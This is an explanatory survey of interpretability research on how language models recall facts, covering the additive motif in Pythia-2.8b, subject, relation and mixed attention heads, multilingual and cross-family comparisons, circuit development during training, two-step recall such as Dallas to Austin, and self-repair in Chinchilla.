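The Google DeepMind team compared the logits of two sports to find the heads that carry an athlete's sport. This cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, so the team could not find the components that make the model answer with a sport rather than something else. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda studied the same model, Pythia-2.8b, but measured the logits of many possible answers separately.

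The researchers found that several groups of components each raise the scores of the right answer and many wrong ones. The wrong answers differ from group to group, so only the right answer gains from every group. They call this the additive motif.

### Ten relations and two lists of answers

The prompts have the form "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The researchers wrote them by hand for ten relations, such as a person's sport, a landmark's country and a food's main macronutrient, with 6 to 15 subjects each. They report 106 prompts, though their counts for the ten relations sum to 93. They kept a prompt if the right answer's logit was among the model's ten highest. This rule is looser than those in the other studies of recall, but the right answer usually had the highest logit.

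The dataset is small because each prompt had to allow only one answer. "The Eiffel Tower is in", for example, fails because both "Paris" and "France" fit. The researchers also wanted to avoid answers that the model could copy from the subject's name, such as "Sydney" for the Sydney Opera House, although that building is among their example subjects for the city relation.

For each prompt, "Summing Up the Facts" uses two sets of other answers, generated with GPT-4 and filtered by hand. Set S contains attributes that fit the subject under some relation, and set R contains attributes that fit the relation for some subject. The correct answer meets both conditions.

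| Subject and relation | Right answer | Others in R | Others in S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobe Bryant's sport | basketball | football, golf | Lakers, NBA |
| The Eiffel Tower's country | France | China, Pakistan | iron, Paris |
| Germany's capital | Berlin | Rome, London | BMW, Rhine |

Wrong answers from both sets rank high in the model's final predictions. For the Colosseum, "Italy" ranks first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. For "Michael Jordan plays in the league called the", "United States" ranks seventh, ahead of the NFL, although the prompt doesn't ask about his country.

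### Splitting a head's output by source token

Chughtai and colleagues divided each head's direct attribution among the positions it attends to. For a head at the last position t, the amount that position j adds to the logit of token v is

contribution of j to v = A(t,j) · (W x(j) · u_v)

where A(t,j) is the head's attention weight on j, W its fixed matrix, x(j) the vector it receives at j, and u_v the unembedding row of v. As before, the formula holds the model's rescaling fixed. Adding up the contributions of the subject's tokens gives the subject part of the head's output, and adding up those of the relation's tokens gives the relation part.

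Suppose a head at "of" puts a weight of 0.5 on "Colosseum" and 0.4 on "country", and we can ignore the other tokens it attends to. These weights are invented, and the example treats "Colosseum" as one token.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| W x · u for "Colosseum" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| W x · u for "country" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Subject part (first row × 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation part (second row × 0.4) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
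| Whole head | 3.2 | 2 | 1.2 |

The split shows that the head adds two Italian words from one position and two countries from another. "Italy" is the only word on both lists, so the head appears to select it in the last row, but it is only adding the two lists together.

For each head, the researchers averaged the subject part and the relation part of the right answer's logit over all prompts for a relation. They call the head a subject head for that relation if the subject part is more than ten times the relation part, a relation head if the relation part is more than ten times the subject part, and a mixed head otherwise.

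### Why subject heads extract attributes nobody asked for

To find out what a subject head extracts, the researchers calculated what it would add to each logit if it put all its attention weight on the last subject position. The same calculation gave the three sport scores for head 16.20, which is one of the subject heads for sport, but here it covers the whole vocabulary. The table shows some of the top tokens, leaving out any to which the head alone would give a probability below 1%.

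| Head | Subject head for | Michael Jordan | Stephen Hawking | The Colosseum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.20 | Sport | basketball, NBA | none | none |
| 21.9 | Sport | basketball, shooting | none | fight |
| 17.2 | Country | USA, America, Chicago | England, Britain, London | Italy, Rome, Roman |
| 17.17 | Country | Jordan, Nile | none | Italy, Rome |

Head 17.17 apparently treats Michael Jordan's surname as the name of the country. Head 21.9 isn't purely a sport head, so it extracts "fight" from the Colosseum. Across 10,000 CounterFact prompts, the tokens the head raised most also included words for alcohol, guns and stocks.

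The relation comes after the name, so it does not affect this calculation, and the head has the same information to copy whatever the prompt goes on to ask. The relation can only affect how much weight the head puts on the name.

For some heads, attention to the subject depends little on what the prompt asks. Head 22.17, which extracts basketball and no other sport, attends strongly to "Michael Jordan" whether the prompt asks about his sport, his country or his language. Some subject heads therefore still raise the score for "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring.

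### Why relation heads raise every plausible answer

Relation heads attend from the last position to words such as "country". Relation head 13.31 is important for both sports and countries. It seems to specialise in places and positions, and the researchers suggest that it raises the scores of sports because place names often begin with a sport, as in "basketball stadium".

For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the top five tokens of the most important relation head are "territory", "territories", "countries", "country" and "England". "France" comes 11th, "Germany" 16th and "Italy" 19th. The head boosts some countries slightly more than others, but these differences hardly change with the subject.

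The word "country" comes after the subject, so its vector could contain information about the Eiffel Tower. In Pythia-2.8b, however, relation heads seem to make little use of that information. Their output appears to be nearly the same for every landmark, so they can't favour the country of a particular one. To test this, the researchers took the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject and patched them into a prompt about another subject with the same relation. For sports, this did no harm on average. For countries, the probability of the right answer didn't fall, though its lead over the other subject's country shrank slightly.

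The MLP layers at the last position have a similar effect. For the Eiffel Tower, their combined output most strongly raises "Niger", "Burk" (the start of Burkina Faso) and "Georgia", and "France" isn't among its top 50 tokens. Enrichment takes place separately, in the MLP layers at the subject's name.

### Heads that read both the subject and the relation

Head 22.15 is a mixed head for sport. On the Michael Jordan prompt, it adds 0.397 to the logit of "basketball" from the subject's name and 1.026 from the relation. The relation part alone adds more to "games", at 1.082, but with the subject part included, "basketball" leads by 1.427 to 1.354.

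The relation part of a mixed head often favours the right answer, which is harder to explain. For the Colosseum, the relation part of head 23.22 raises "Italy" more than any other token. This is probably because earlier heads have copied information about the subject to the relation's tokens.

The researchers tested this by blocking every relation token except the last from attending to the subject. "Italy" then fell from first to 16th in the relation part of head 23.22, and from first to 78th in that of head 21.23. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the right answer fell by an average of 167 places, but nearly all of that average comes from one combination in which it already ranked below 22,000th. The median fall was two places, and in three combinations the right answer rose. The Colosseum results are good evidence of such copying, but little can be inferred from the average about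 how common it is.

Other researchers have also found this copying. In *Back Attention*, Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) traced logits through the layers and positions of language models and distinguished four stages in recalling a single fact: enrichment and extraction at the subject's tokens, then enrichment and extraction at the relation's tokens.

Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary of the mixed category is fuzzy. Head 26.8 counts as mixed for countries, but on the Colosseum prompt its subject part adds 0.963 to "Italy" and its relation part only 0.109, a ratio of nearly nine to one, which is close to the cutoff for a subject head.

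### How "Italy" wins

Head 26.8 adds 1.206 to the logit of "Rome" and 1.072 to that of "Italy", the correct answer, so on its own it favors "Rome". Head 23.22 adds 0.938 to "Rome" and 1.257 to "Italy". Together they add 2.144 to "Rome" and 2.329 to "Italy", so their combined effect favors "Italy".

The same can happen with whole groups of components. The figures in this table are invented, but the final order of the three words matches the model's real prediction.

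| Components | Italy | Albania | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| MLP layers | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Only the mixed heads would give the right answer on their own. The total for "Italy" is 2.2 higher than the total for "Albania", and because the softmax uses exponentials, this makes "Italy" about nine times as likely. The researchers suggest that a little support for wrong answers therefore does little harm. They also speculate that a model can more easily add up several simple computations than carry out a long one that produces only the right answer.

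The paper defines a model's computation of an answer as additive if several components independently raise the right answer, these components differ in which other answers they raise, and their contributions add up on the right answer even if some components alone would raise a different answer most. The second condition rules out two copies of the same component, which would only make the model more confident.

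They illustrate this with a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12 and −0.5 for 8. It is positive when the number is divisible by 6 and negative otherwise, although neither component tests for divisibility by 6 on its own.

### How much each group contributes

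Among the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. These proportions depend on the relation. For sports, the top ten consisted of two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads, while for countries they consisted of four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads.

Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the logit. More than half of the total comes from relation heads and MLP layers, which raise wrong answers of the same kind about as much as the right one. They make the model more likely to name a country but hardly affect which one.

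The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and kept all other components unchanged so that none could compensate. The table shows how much this increased the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer.

| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLP layers |
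|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Country of a landmark | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Capital city | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Sports league | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| Professor's university | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| Main macronutrient | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |
| Maker of a product | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
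| Person's country | 1.16 | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |

Removing the relation heads lowers the typical probability of the right country for a landmark from about 60% to under 2%. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that removing any group of heads does significant harm for every relation, but two of the figures don't fit this well. Removing the subject heads lowers the typical probability of the right sport only from about 51% to 45%, probably because the mixed heads also read the sport from the name. Removing the relation heads lowers the typical probability of the right macronutrient only from about 20% to 17%.

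### Does the last position query the subject?

In the three-step account, the relation reaches the last position, where attention heads then use it to extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues describe this as the last position "querying" the subject. The additive account also includes the enriched subject and the attention heads that read it. Chughtai and colleagues also found subject, relation and mixed heads in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the two models Geva and colleagues used, though they checked only sports and countries in those models.

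The additive account gives the relation a larger role, because the relation's tokens supply possible answers as well as indicating what to look for. This could explain why some extraction events remained when Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject. It also fits the correct predictions in which no layer ranks the answer first.

The order in which information arrives is consistent with both accounts. In Pythia-2.8b, the relation heads that the researchers list are in layers 13, 14 and 18, while the subject heads are in layers 16 to 22. These positions alone would produce the order that Geva and colleagues observed in their models, even if the heads that read the subject made no use of the relation.

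At extraction events, the answer ranked about 1,000th in the subject's vector and first in the attention output. A head's fixed matrix could produce this change by itself, so this evidence that attention promotes the answer can also be explained without a query. Head 17.2, for example, turns the Colosseum's vector into "Italy" and "Rome" without any information about the relation.

The two accounts conflict over how the model selects the requested attribute. If the last position queried the subject, heads should attend to the subject mainly when the prompt asks for something they can extract. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such heads, all concerned with countries. One of them, head 17.2, attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or city. The researchers therefore consider this mechanism relatively unimportant. But their published comparison of attention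 across relations is limited to several subject heads and one subject, Michael Jordan. Some of those heads attended differently from prompt to prompt, in ways the researchers couldn't interpret.

Direct attribution can also hide the effect of a head's query. In an invented example, a head would add 4 to the logit of "Italy" if it put all its attention on "Colosseum". It puts a weight of 0.2 there when the prompt is about the building's age and 0.6 when it is about the country, so its contribution rises from 0.8 to 2.4. Direct attribution assigns the whole 2.4 to the subject, even though the relation tripled the contribution. The accounts may differ on this point only because one counts what heads write and the other includes what determines where they attend.

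A similar problem affects the relation part, because the method records which token a head read from but not where the information at that token originated. If an earlier head has copied "Italy" to "country", the method attributes that information to the relation. The researchers warn that the split could mislead in longer texts, where models store information at intermediate tokens. In the mood stories, for example, the method would attribute the preference stored at the comma to the comma itself.

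### Larger and newer models

In Pythia-6.9b, a relation head's output can vary with the subject. Head 26.6 attends only to the relation, but it favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked the relation's tokens from attending to the name, the head raised the same set of sports for every player. They conclude that larger models may use more sophisticated circuits, and they don't claim to have found every mechanism even in Pythia-2.8b.

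Later studies have reused the method more than they have tested the account. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) sorts heads into the same three groups under slightly different names. Popovič and Färber trained classifiers on the outputs of individual heads in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models to identify which of five relations a text expresses. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time with the full outputs, but only about 65% of the time with just the part that came from the subject's last token. Much of the information about the relation therefore seems to come from other tokens, although these results don't show whether the model uses it.

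*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) provides evidence more favourable to querying. The study tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". In every layer, changing the relation had a far larger effect than changing the year on which heads attended to the last subject position.

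They then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to that position depended most on the relation, and removed only what these heads copied from that position to the last one. This changed the model's top prediction in 52% to 67% of cases, on prompts they had not used to select the heads. Removing the same kind of contribution, matched for size, from random heads in the same layers changed it in only 8% to 12%.

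So in these models, the heads that matter most for reading the subject are the ones whose attention depends on the relation. This is hard to reconcile with the view that this dependence is unimportant. But the experiment removed everything these heads copied from the subject. To show that the relation selects the answer through these heads, an experiment would have to keep what they copy and replace only their attention weights with those from a prompt about another relation.

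Niwa and colleagues also found two contributions that add together. Information about the year reaches the answer partly through the subject's vector and partly through direct attention from the last position to the year. They measured how much each route alone raised the right answer relative to an answer from another year. In three of the models, the sum of the two effects was within 5% of the effect of both routes together, and in the fourth it was 7% lower.

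On the direct route, nearly all of the effect depends on MLP layers at the last position, which turn the year into a preference for the club Ronaldo played for that year. In Pythia-2.8b, the MLP layers at that position raised the scores of many possible answers without favouring the right one, so this part of the additive account doesn't hold for prompts that include a year.

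## Factual recall in other model families, languages and training stages

Experiments on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-2.8b led to an account of recall in which MLP layers enrich the subject's representation and attention heads then carry the answer, or part of it, to the last position. All three models were trained mostly on English text and tested with English prompts. Researchers have since repeated some of these experiments with other languages and newer models. The last subject position still matters in most of the repeated experiments, but the division of work between attention and MLP layers varies.

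### Facts in eleven languages

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) studies three models trained on many languages. XGLM (32 layers, 7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (42 layers, 9 billion) are decoder-only models, which process text from left to right as GPT-2 does. The third model, mT5-xl (3.7 billion), has an encoder and a decoder of 24 layers each. The encoder processes the whole prompt, with a marker where the answer belongs, and the decoder generates the answer. The decoder's heads get information about the prompt by attending to the encoder's vectors, which is called cross-attention.

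The researchers used facts in English and ten other languages and, for each model, kept the facts it completed correctly. XGLM got 1,812 facts right in English, 418 in Turkish and 6 in Japanese. They left out a language if a model got too few facts right in it, so the results apply to languages that each model handles reasonably well.

The first experiments used causal tracing. In EuroLLM, as in GPT-2 XL, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject position had a strong effect. In mT5 the effect extended through all the encoder's layers, and the first subject token mattered almost as much as the last. XGLM showed no such effect, even in English. Within each model the pattern was similar in every language, so the difference seems to come from the model rather than the language.

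In attention knockout experiments, blocking the last position from attending to the subject did the most harm in later layers, similar to the result in GPT-2 XL. The results for the rest of the prompt were harder to interpret. In GPT-2 XL, information from these words reached the last position before the subject's information did. In XGLM, blocking them did the most harm in early layers but still mattered at the end, while in EuroLLM and mT5 the harm peaked once in early layers and again in late ones. These words express the relation, but they also indicate which language the answer should be in, so the knockout results don't show when information about the relation itself arrives.

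### MLP layers that extract the answer

XGLM and EuroLLM differ most clearly from GPT-2 XL in which layers extract the answer. A layer extracts the answer when its output at the last position has the final answer as its top token. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP layers produced many of these extraction events. Because the MLP layers might only have been repeating an answer that attention had already extracted, Fierro and colleagues separately counted the MLP events with no earlier extraction by attention. In most languages, MLP layers did extract the answer first. In English, attention did most of the extraction, as in GPT-2 XL.

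In mT5, cross-attention extracted most of the answers, with peaks in layers 19 and 22, and MLP layers had a smaller role. The rates varied between languages in all three models. The researchers suggest that this may be due to the strict measure, which counts only the top token.

The MLP result may also reflect a weakness of vocabulary projection, which doesn't detect an answer if attention delivers it in a form that an MLP layer must still convert. For example, the MLP layer might turn the idea of Berlin into the Russian word for it. English could differ because the models' shared representation is closer to English words. The counts of extraction events don't rule out this explanation.

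### First the relation, then the language

Fierro and colleagues patched the last position's vector from one prompt into another to find out when that position receives the relation and the language. For example, they inserted the vector from "The capital of France is" at the same layer of "The language spoken in Germany is". In the middle layers, this often produced "Berlin", which combines the relation from the first prompt with the subject from the second. In later layers, it produced "Paris". The last position therefore contains the relation before the answer.

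The answer changed from "Berlin" to "Paris" at the layers where extraction events peaked in English. This supports using vocabulary projection to identify the layers where extraction happens, at least in English. If the answer had reached the last position at an earlier layer, in a form that the projection couldn't detect, patching there would still have transferred it and produced "Paris".

The experiment doesn't show whether the last position queries the subject. If it does, the inserted vector directs attention heads to extract the capital, "Berlin", from "Germany". But the additive account also predicts "Berlin", because the inserted vector favours capitals and the heads that read "Germany" add German attributes.

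The researchers then inserted vectors from English prompts into prompts in other languages. In one version, both prompts had the same relation but different subjects, such as "France's capital is" and the Spanish for "The capital of Germany is". If the model answered "Berlin", in English, that shows the vector carried the language but not yet the answer. In the other, the prompts had the same subject but different relations, such as "France's capital is" and the Spanish for "The official language of France is". If the model answered "París", in Spanish, that shows the vector carried the relation without the language.

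The table gives the share of prompt pairs with each result.

| Second prompt | Language carried: XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 | Relation carried alone: XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26.0% | 34.2% | 21.5% | 18.0% | 41.7% | 0.8% |
| Vietnamese | 34.4% | 16.1% | 20.2% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Turkish | 16.4% | 25.4% | 26.2% | 36.4% | 56.9% | 2.9% |
| Russian | 51.4% | 63.5% | 36.1% | 64.8% | 61.7% | 6.3% |
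| Arabic | 39.5% | 65.7% | 31.9% | 40.1% | 52.8% | 1.9% |

In the decoder-only models XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation usually reaches the last position before the language does. In mT5, the two arrive at about the same layers, so the relation rarely appears alone. The researchers point out that mT5's decoder can read the same encoder vectors in every layer, so it doesn't need to read them in stages. Vietnamese is an exception among the decoder-only results. A lack of training doesn't fully explain this exception, because XGLM's training data covered Vietnamese, though EuroLLM's didn't.

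Fierro and colleagues conclude that enrichment is largely independent of language, while extraction depends on it. A vector from an English prompt can retrieve a fact from a Russian or Arabic subject. But swapping in vectors this way fails for many pairs, so some of the information may still be language-specific.

### Early attention in Qwen

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compares 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact prompts that each model completes correctly. DeepSeek made its models in this comparison by further training existing Qwen and LLaMA models, so they aren't an independent family. Each mostly behaves like the model it came from.

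The researchers began with causal tracing at the last subject position. In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLP layers had the largest effect. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them, early attention layers also had a large effect.

They then restored the subject's vector but held either the attention outputs or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values in the layers where each had seemed most important. The table shows how much of the recovery disappeared.

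| Model | Attention held corrupted | MLP held corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, MLP layers matter far more than attention in all four models, and Qwen depends on attention less than GPT-2 XL does. The researchers argue that the test underestimates attention because information can take another route when one attention layer is disabled. They trust a third test more. In it, they set attention or MLP outputs at the last subject position to zero in five neighbouring layers and measured the attributes rate.

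Their version of the rate also includes words with similar meanings. Under the similarity threshold, "computer" and "laptop" match, but "movie" and "cinema" do not. Removing early attention outputs greatly lowered the rate in Qwen, while in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B the large drop came from removing early MLP outputs.

The researchers conclude from these results that Qwen models store many facts in their early attention layers. But the three tests would give the same results if early attention prepared the subject's vector and MLP layers then looked up the facts. Restoring the whole vector would supply what attention had prepared, so corrupting later attention would do little harm. Removing attention from the start would leave the MLP layers without the input they need. Early attention has this role in Pythia, where it joins the tokens of an athlete's name.

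The researchers repeated the causal tracing with 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens, to test whether joining tokens also explains the Qwen result. Early attention still mattered more in the Qwen models than in the GPT models, so if attention prepares the vector, it must do more than join the pieces of a name. In all the models, the token right after the subject also became more important, perhaps because a one-token subject gives the model fewer positions in which to gather information.

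The division between families also has exceptions. GPT-2 Large showed an effect of early attention, and LLaMA-3.2-3B lost many related words when the researchers removed its early attention outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B depended on both kinds of layer, while the 7B version gave inconsistent results.

The researchers looked for a design choice that could explain the difference and found none. The size of the MLP layers doesn't explain it, because LLaMA-3.1-8B's are only slightly larger than Qwen-2.5-14B's, yet the two models show opposite patterns. The number of heads doesn't explain it either, since Qwen models with 336 and 1,920 heads both depend on early attention, while GPT-2 XL, with 1,200, depends mainly on MLP layers. Nor does the way attention heads are grouped, since LLaMA and Qwen use the same method despite their opposite patterns, and GPT-2 XL doesn't use it. The remaining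 differences include training data, whose effect this comparison can't isolate.

### A recall circuit during training

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied how such a circuit develops in OLMo-7B, an open model with published copies from throughout its training. The researchers used 40 copies from the first 838 billion tokens of training and the final model, trained on 2.7 trillion. Their 160 facts cover ten relations, such as a country's capital or a film's director. They chose facts that the final model completed with a probability above 75%, so the set excludes any it had learned and later forgotten.

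The model learned facts about places and athletes' sports before facts whose answers are people's names. Accuracy first reached 80% after 104 billion tokens for the first group and 293 billion for the second. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that people's names are harder because the model has more of them to choose from. Frequency could also explain the difference. In their word counts, the subjects and answers in the first group appear about 92,000 times each on average in a large collection of text, compared with 2,000 for the second, so the model probably had far more opportunities to learn the first group.

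The researchers found the circuit with information flow routes, a method that starts from a predicted token and works backwards through the model. At each step it keeps only the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold. This takes much less compute than patching, so they could apply it to every copy of the model. But it measures contributions without intervening on the model, so it doesn't test whether the prediction depends on the components it finds.

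They traced a circuit for each token in each sentence and assigned roles to the 1,024 attention heads based on the circuits they appeared in. A general head appears in more than 10% of the circuits for all tokens. The other roles use the same threshold for narrower groups of tokens, and a head gets only the broadest role it qualifies for. The last column shows how often a head kept its role from one copy to the next.

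| Role | Tokens whose circuits count | Heads in first copy | Heads in final model | Kept role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | All tokens | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | Subjects and answers | 0 | 13 | 45% |
| Relation-answer | Answers for one relation | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Answer-specific | Answer to one fact | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| No role | None of these | 911 | 601 | 96% |

(The figures for entity heads and heads with no role follow from the published totals.)

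General attention heads appeared first in training and mostly kept their roles, while more specialised heads appeared later and often changed roles. About 29% of answer-specific heads had no role at the next checkpoint. Heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less often than those in earlier or later layers.

The answer-specific heads also overlapped little between the last intermediate copy and the final model. Of the heads that had this role in either, only about 20% had it in both. That copy comes less than a third of the way through training, although Hakimi and colleagues describe it as just before the final model. The low overlap therefore shows that these heads changed later in training, but not that the circuit was still unstable at the end.

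Some of the turnover may also be noise. The answer-specific role depends on the circuit for a single answer, often only one token long, so a small change in a head's contribution can push the head above or below the threshold. The general role is averaged over many tokens, so it is less sensitive.

All 32 MLP layers contributed throughout training, mostly in general roles. When accuracy passed 80%, many specialised in particular relations, but they usually returned to a general role later. The researchers warn that their 90% threshold for MLP layers may exaggerate the layers' stability. Each layer also contains thousands of neurons, which could change while the layer keeps the same role.

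### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some prompts require two facts. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a model can first recall that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for this intermediate step in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a network to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time, and traced how these features influence one another. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, though places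 that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention. They present these swaps as examples of the mechanism and don't estimate how often it operates.

The tracing also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model partly bypasses Texas. It doesn't explain why heads attend where they do, because it takes the attention weights from the original run as fixed. It includes error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, they found one path from his name to "basketball" and another from the word "sport" to sports in general, much as the additive account predicts.

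### Two-step recall in open models

Later studies found the intermediate step in smaller models that anyone can download. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, traced 100 similar prompts in Gemma-2-2B, half about US states and half about countries. They had GPT-5 mini describe the features and group those with related meanings. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 prompts, and human reviewers found features it had missed in two of the others. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. The effect also appeared on prompts the model normally got wrong, so representing the intermediate state or country doesn't guarantee the right capital.

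*ADAG* (2026) traces the Dallas prompt through individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering a group of neurons labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Steering several other groups left "Austin" at about 96%. This result shows that the information in the "Dallas Texas" group matters, but because the group includes both Dallas and Texas, it doesn't separate the two steps (Dallas to Texas, then Texas to Austin).

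*MicroLens* (2026) gives the clearest evidence about where the steps occur. It examines Gemma-3-4B-it with the J-lens, an alternative to vocabulary projection. "Texas" becomes readable at the word "Dallas" from about layer 6 and at the last position at layer 23, where "Austin" follows at layer 26. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" in layer 21 changes the answer to "Sacramento". This agrees with the order of the readings, since "Texas" has not yet appeared at the last position in layer 21.

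The result resembles the three-step account, with enrichment at the subject and an extra recall step at the end of the prompt. It also suggests that vocabulary projection can detect enrichment many layers after it happens. With that method, "Texas" isn't readable at "Dallas" until layer 22.

The diagrams of this circuit are much simpler than the graphs they summarize. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the graph for the Dallas prompt in a Gemma model has 1,182 features. A published human summary uses 22 of them, and the paper's automatic method groups 458 of them.

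### Where the tracings place each step

The table covers the main models. A dash means that the experiments did not locate the step.

| Model | Method | Enrichment | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Knockout, removal of outputs, vocabulary projection | Early MLP layers at the last subject position | Mainly upper attention layers at the last position |
| Pythia-2.8b | Patching, direct attribution | MLP layers 2 to 6 at the end of an athlete's name, after attention in layers 0 and 1 | Several groups of heads at the last position, with MLP layers raising plausible answers |
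| XGLM | Causal tracing, knockout, vocabulary projection | No early MLP effect | MLP layers in most languages, attention in English |
| EuroLLM | Same as XGLM | Early MLP layers at the last subject position | MLP layers in most languages, attention in English |
| mT5-xl | Same as XGLM | MLP layers throughout the encoder | Cross-attention, with peaks in layers 19 and 22 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Causal tracing, removal of outputs | Early MLP layers at the last subject position | — |
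| Qwen-2.5 models | Causal tracing, removal of outputs | Early attention and MLP layers at the last subject position | — |
| OLMo-7B | Information flow routes | — | — |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Feature tracing and swaps | Dallas features activate Texas features | Texas and "capital" features raise "Austin"; attention unexplained |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | J-lens and swaps | "Texas" at "Dallas" from about layer 6 | "Texas" at the last position in layer 23, "Austin" in layer 26 |

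## Why the tracing methods gave different answers

Studies of the same model disagree about which layers supply its facts. In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in the middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name, while Geva and colleagues emphasised the early MLP layers. Studies also found that attention does most of the answer extraction in GPT-2 XL, while in XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP layers often extract the answer first. For sentiment, patching along similar directions has very different effects.

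Most of these results are compatible, because the methods measure different things. But some of the conclusions go further than the measurements, especially the conclusion that the model stores a fact in the layer with the largest effect.

### Two heads that write one direction

In a hypothetical network, two attention heads can write to the sentiment direction at a comma. Head A normally adds 1.0 and head B adds nothing. If a researcher removes head A, head B adds 0.8.

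| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution in a normal run | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ablating one head | 0.2 | 0 |
| Restoring one head's output in a run without sentiment | 1.0 | 0 |

Direct attribution assigns the whole value to A because A wrote all of it. Ablating A lowers the projection only from 1.0 to 0.8. In the last row, the researcher has removed the sentiment from the text, so neither head has anything to copy. Restoring A's normal output then brings the projection back to 1.0.

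All these figures are correct. Direct attribution measures what A wrote in this run, and ablation measures how much the network depends on A when B can replace most of its output. A researcher who used only ablation might dismiss A as unimportant. None of the three tests reveals B, which matters only when A is missing. To find B, the researcher has to remove both heads and compare the drop of 1.0 with the drop of 0.2 for A alone.

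### Self-repair in Chinchilla

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. For each attention and MLP layer at the last position, they compared the layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with the drop in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with outputs from other prompts.

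For most prompts and layers, the replacement did less damage than the loss of the direct contribution alone, even though the replacement also disturbs later layers that use the output. The two measures agreed well only in the late layers.

Part of the reason is that when one attention layer is removed, others make up for the loss. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 in one example, layer 20 contributed much more than usual, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

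Late MLP layers also reduce the damage from removing an attention layer, because they normally lower the logit of the top answer and lower it less when the attention layer that raised it is missing. Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to a logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 1.5, which leaves 2.5. If the MLP layer subtracts nothing once the attention layer is gone, the logit falls by 2.5 instead of 4, even though no other component has replaced the attention layer's contribution. A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that the model has a backup.

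In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer's direct effect was most closely related to the compensation at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variation. Almost all the compensation there came from MLP layers subtracting less from the logit.

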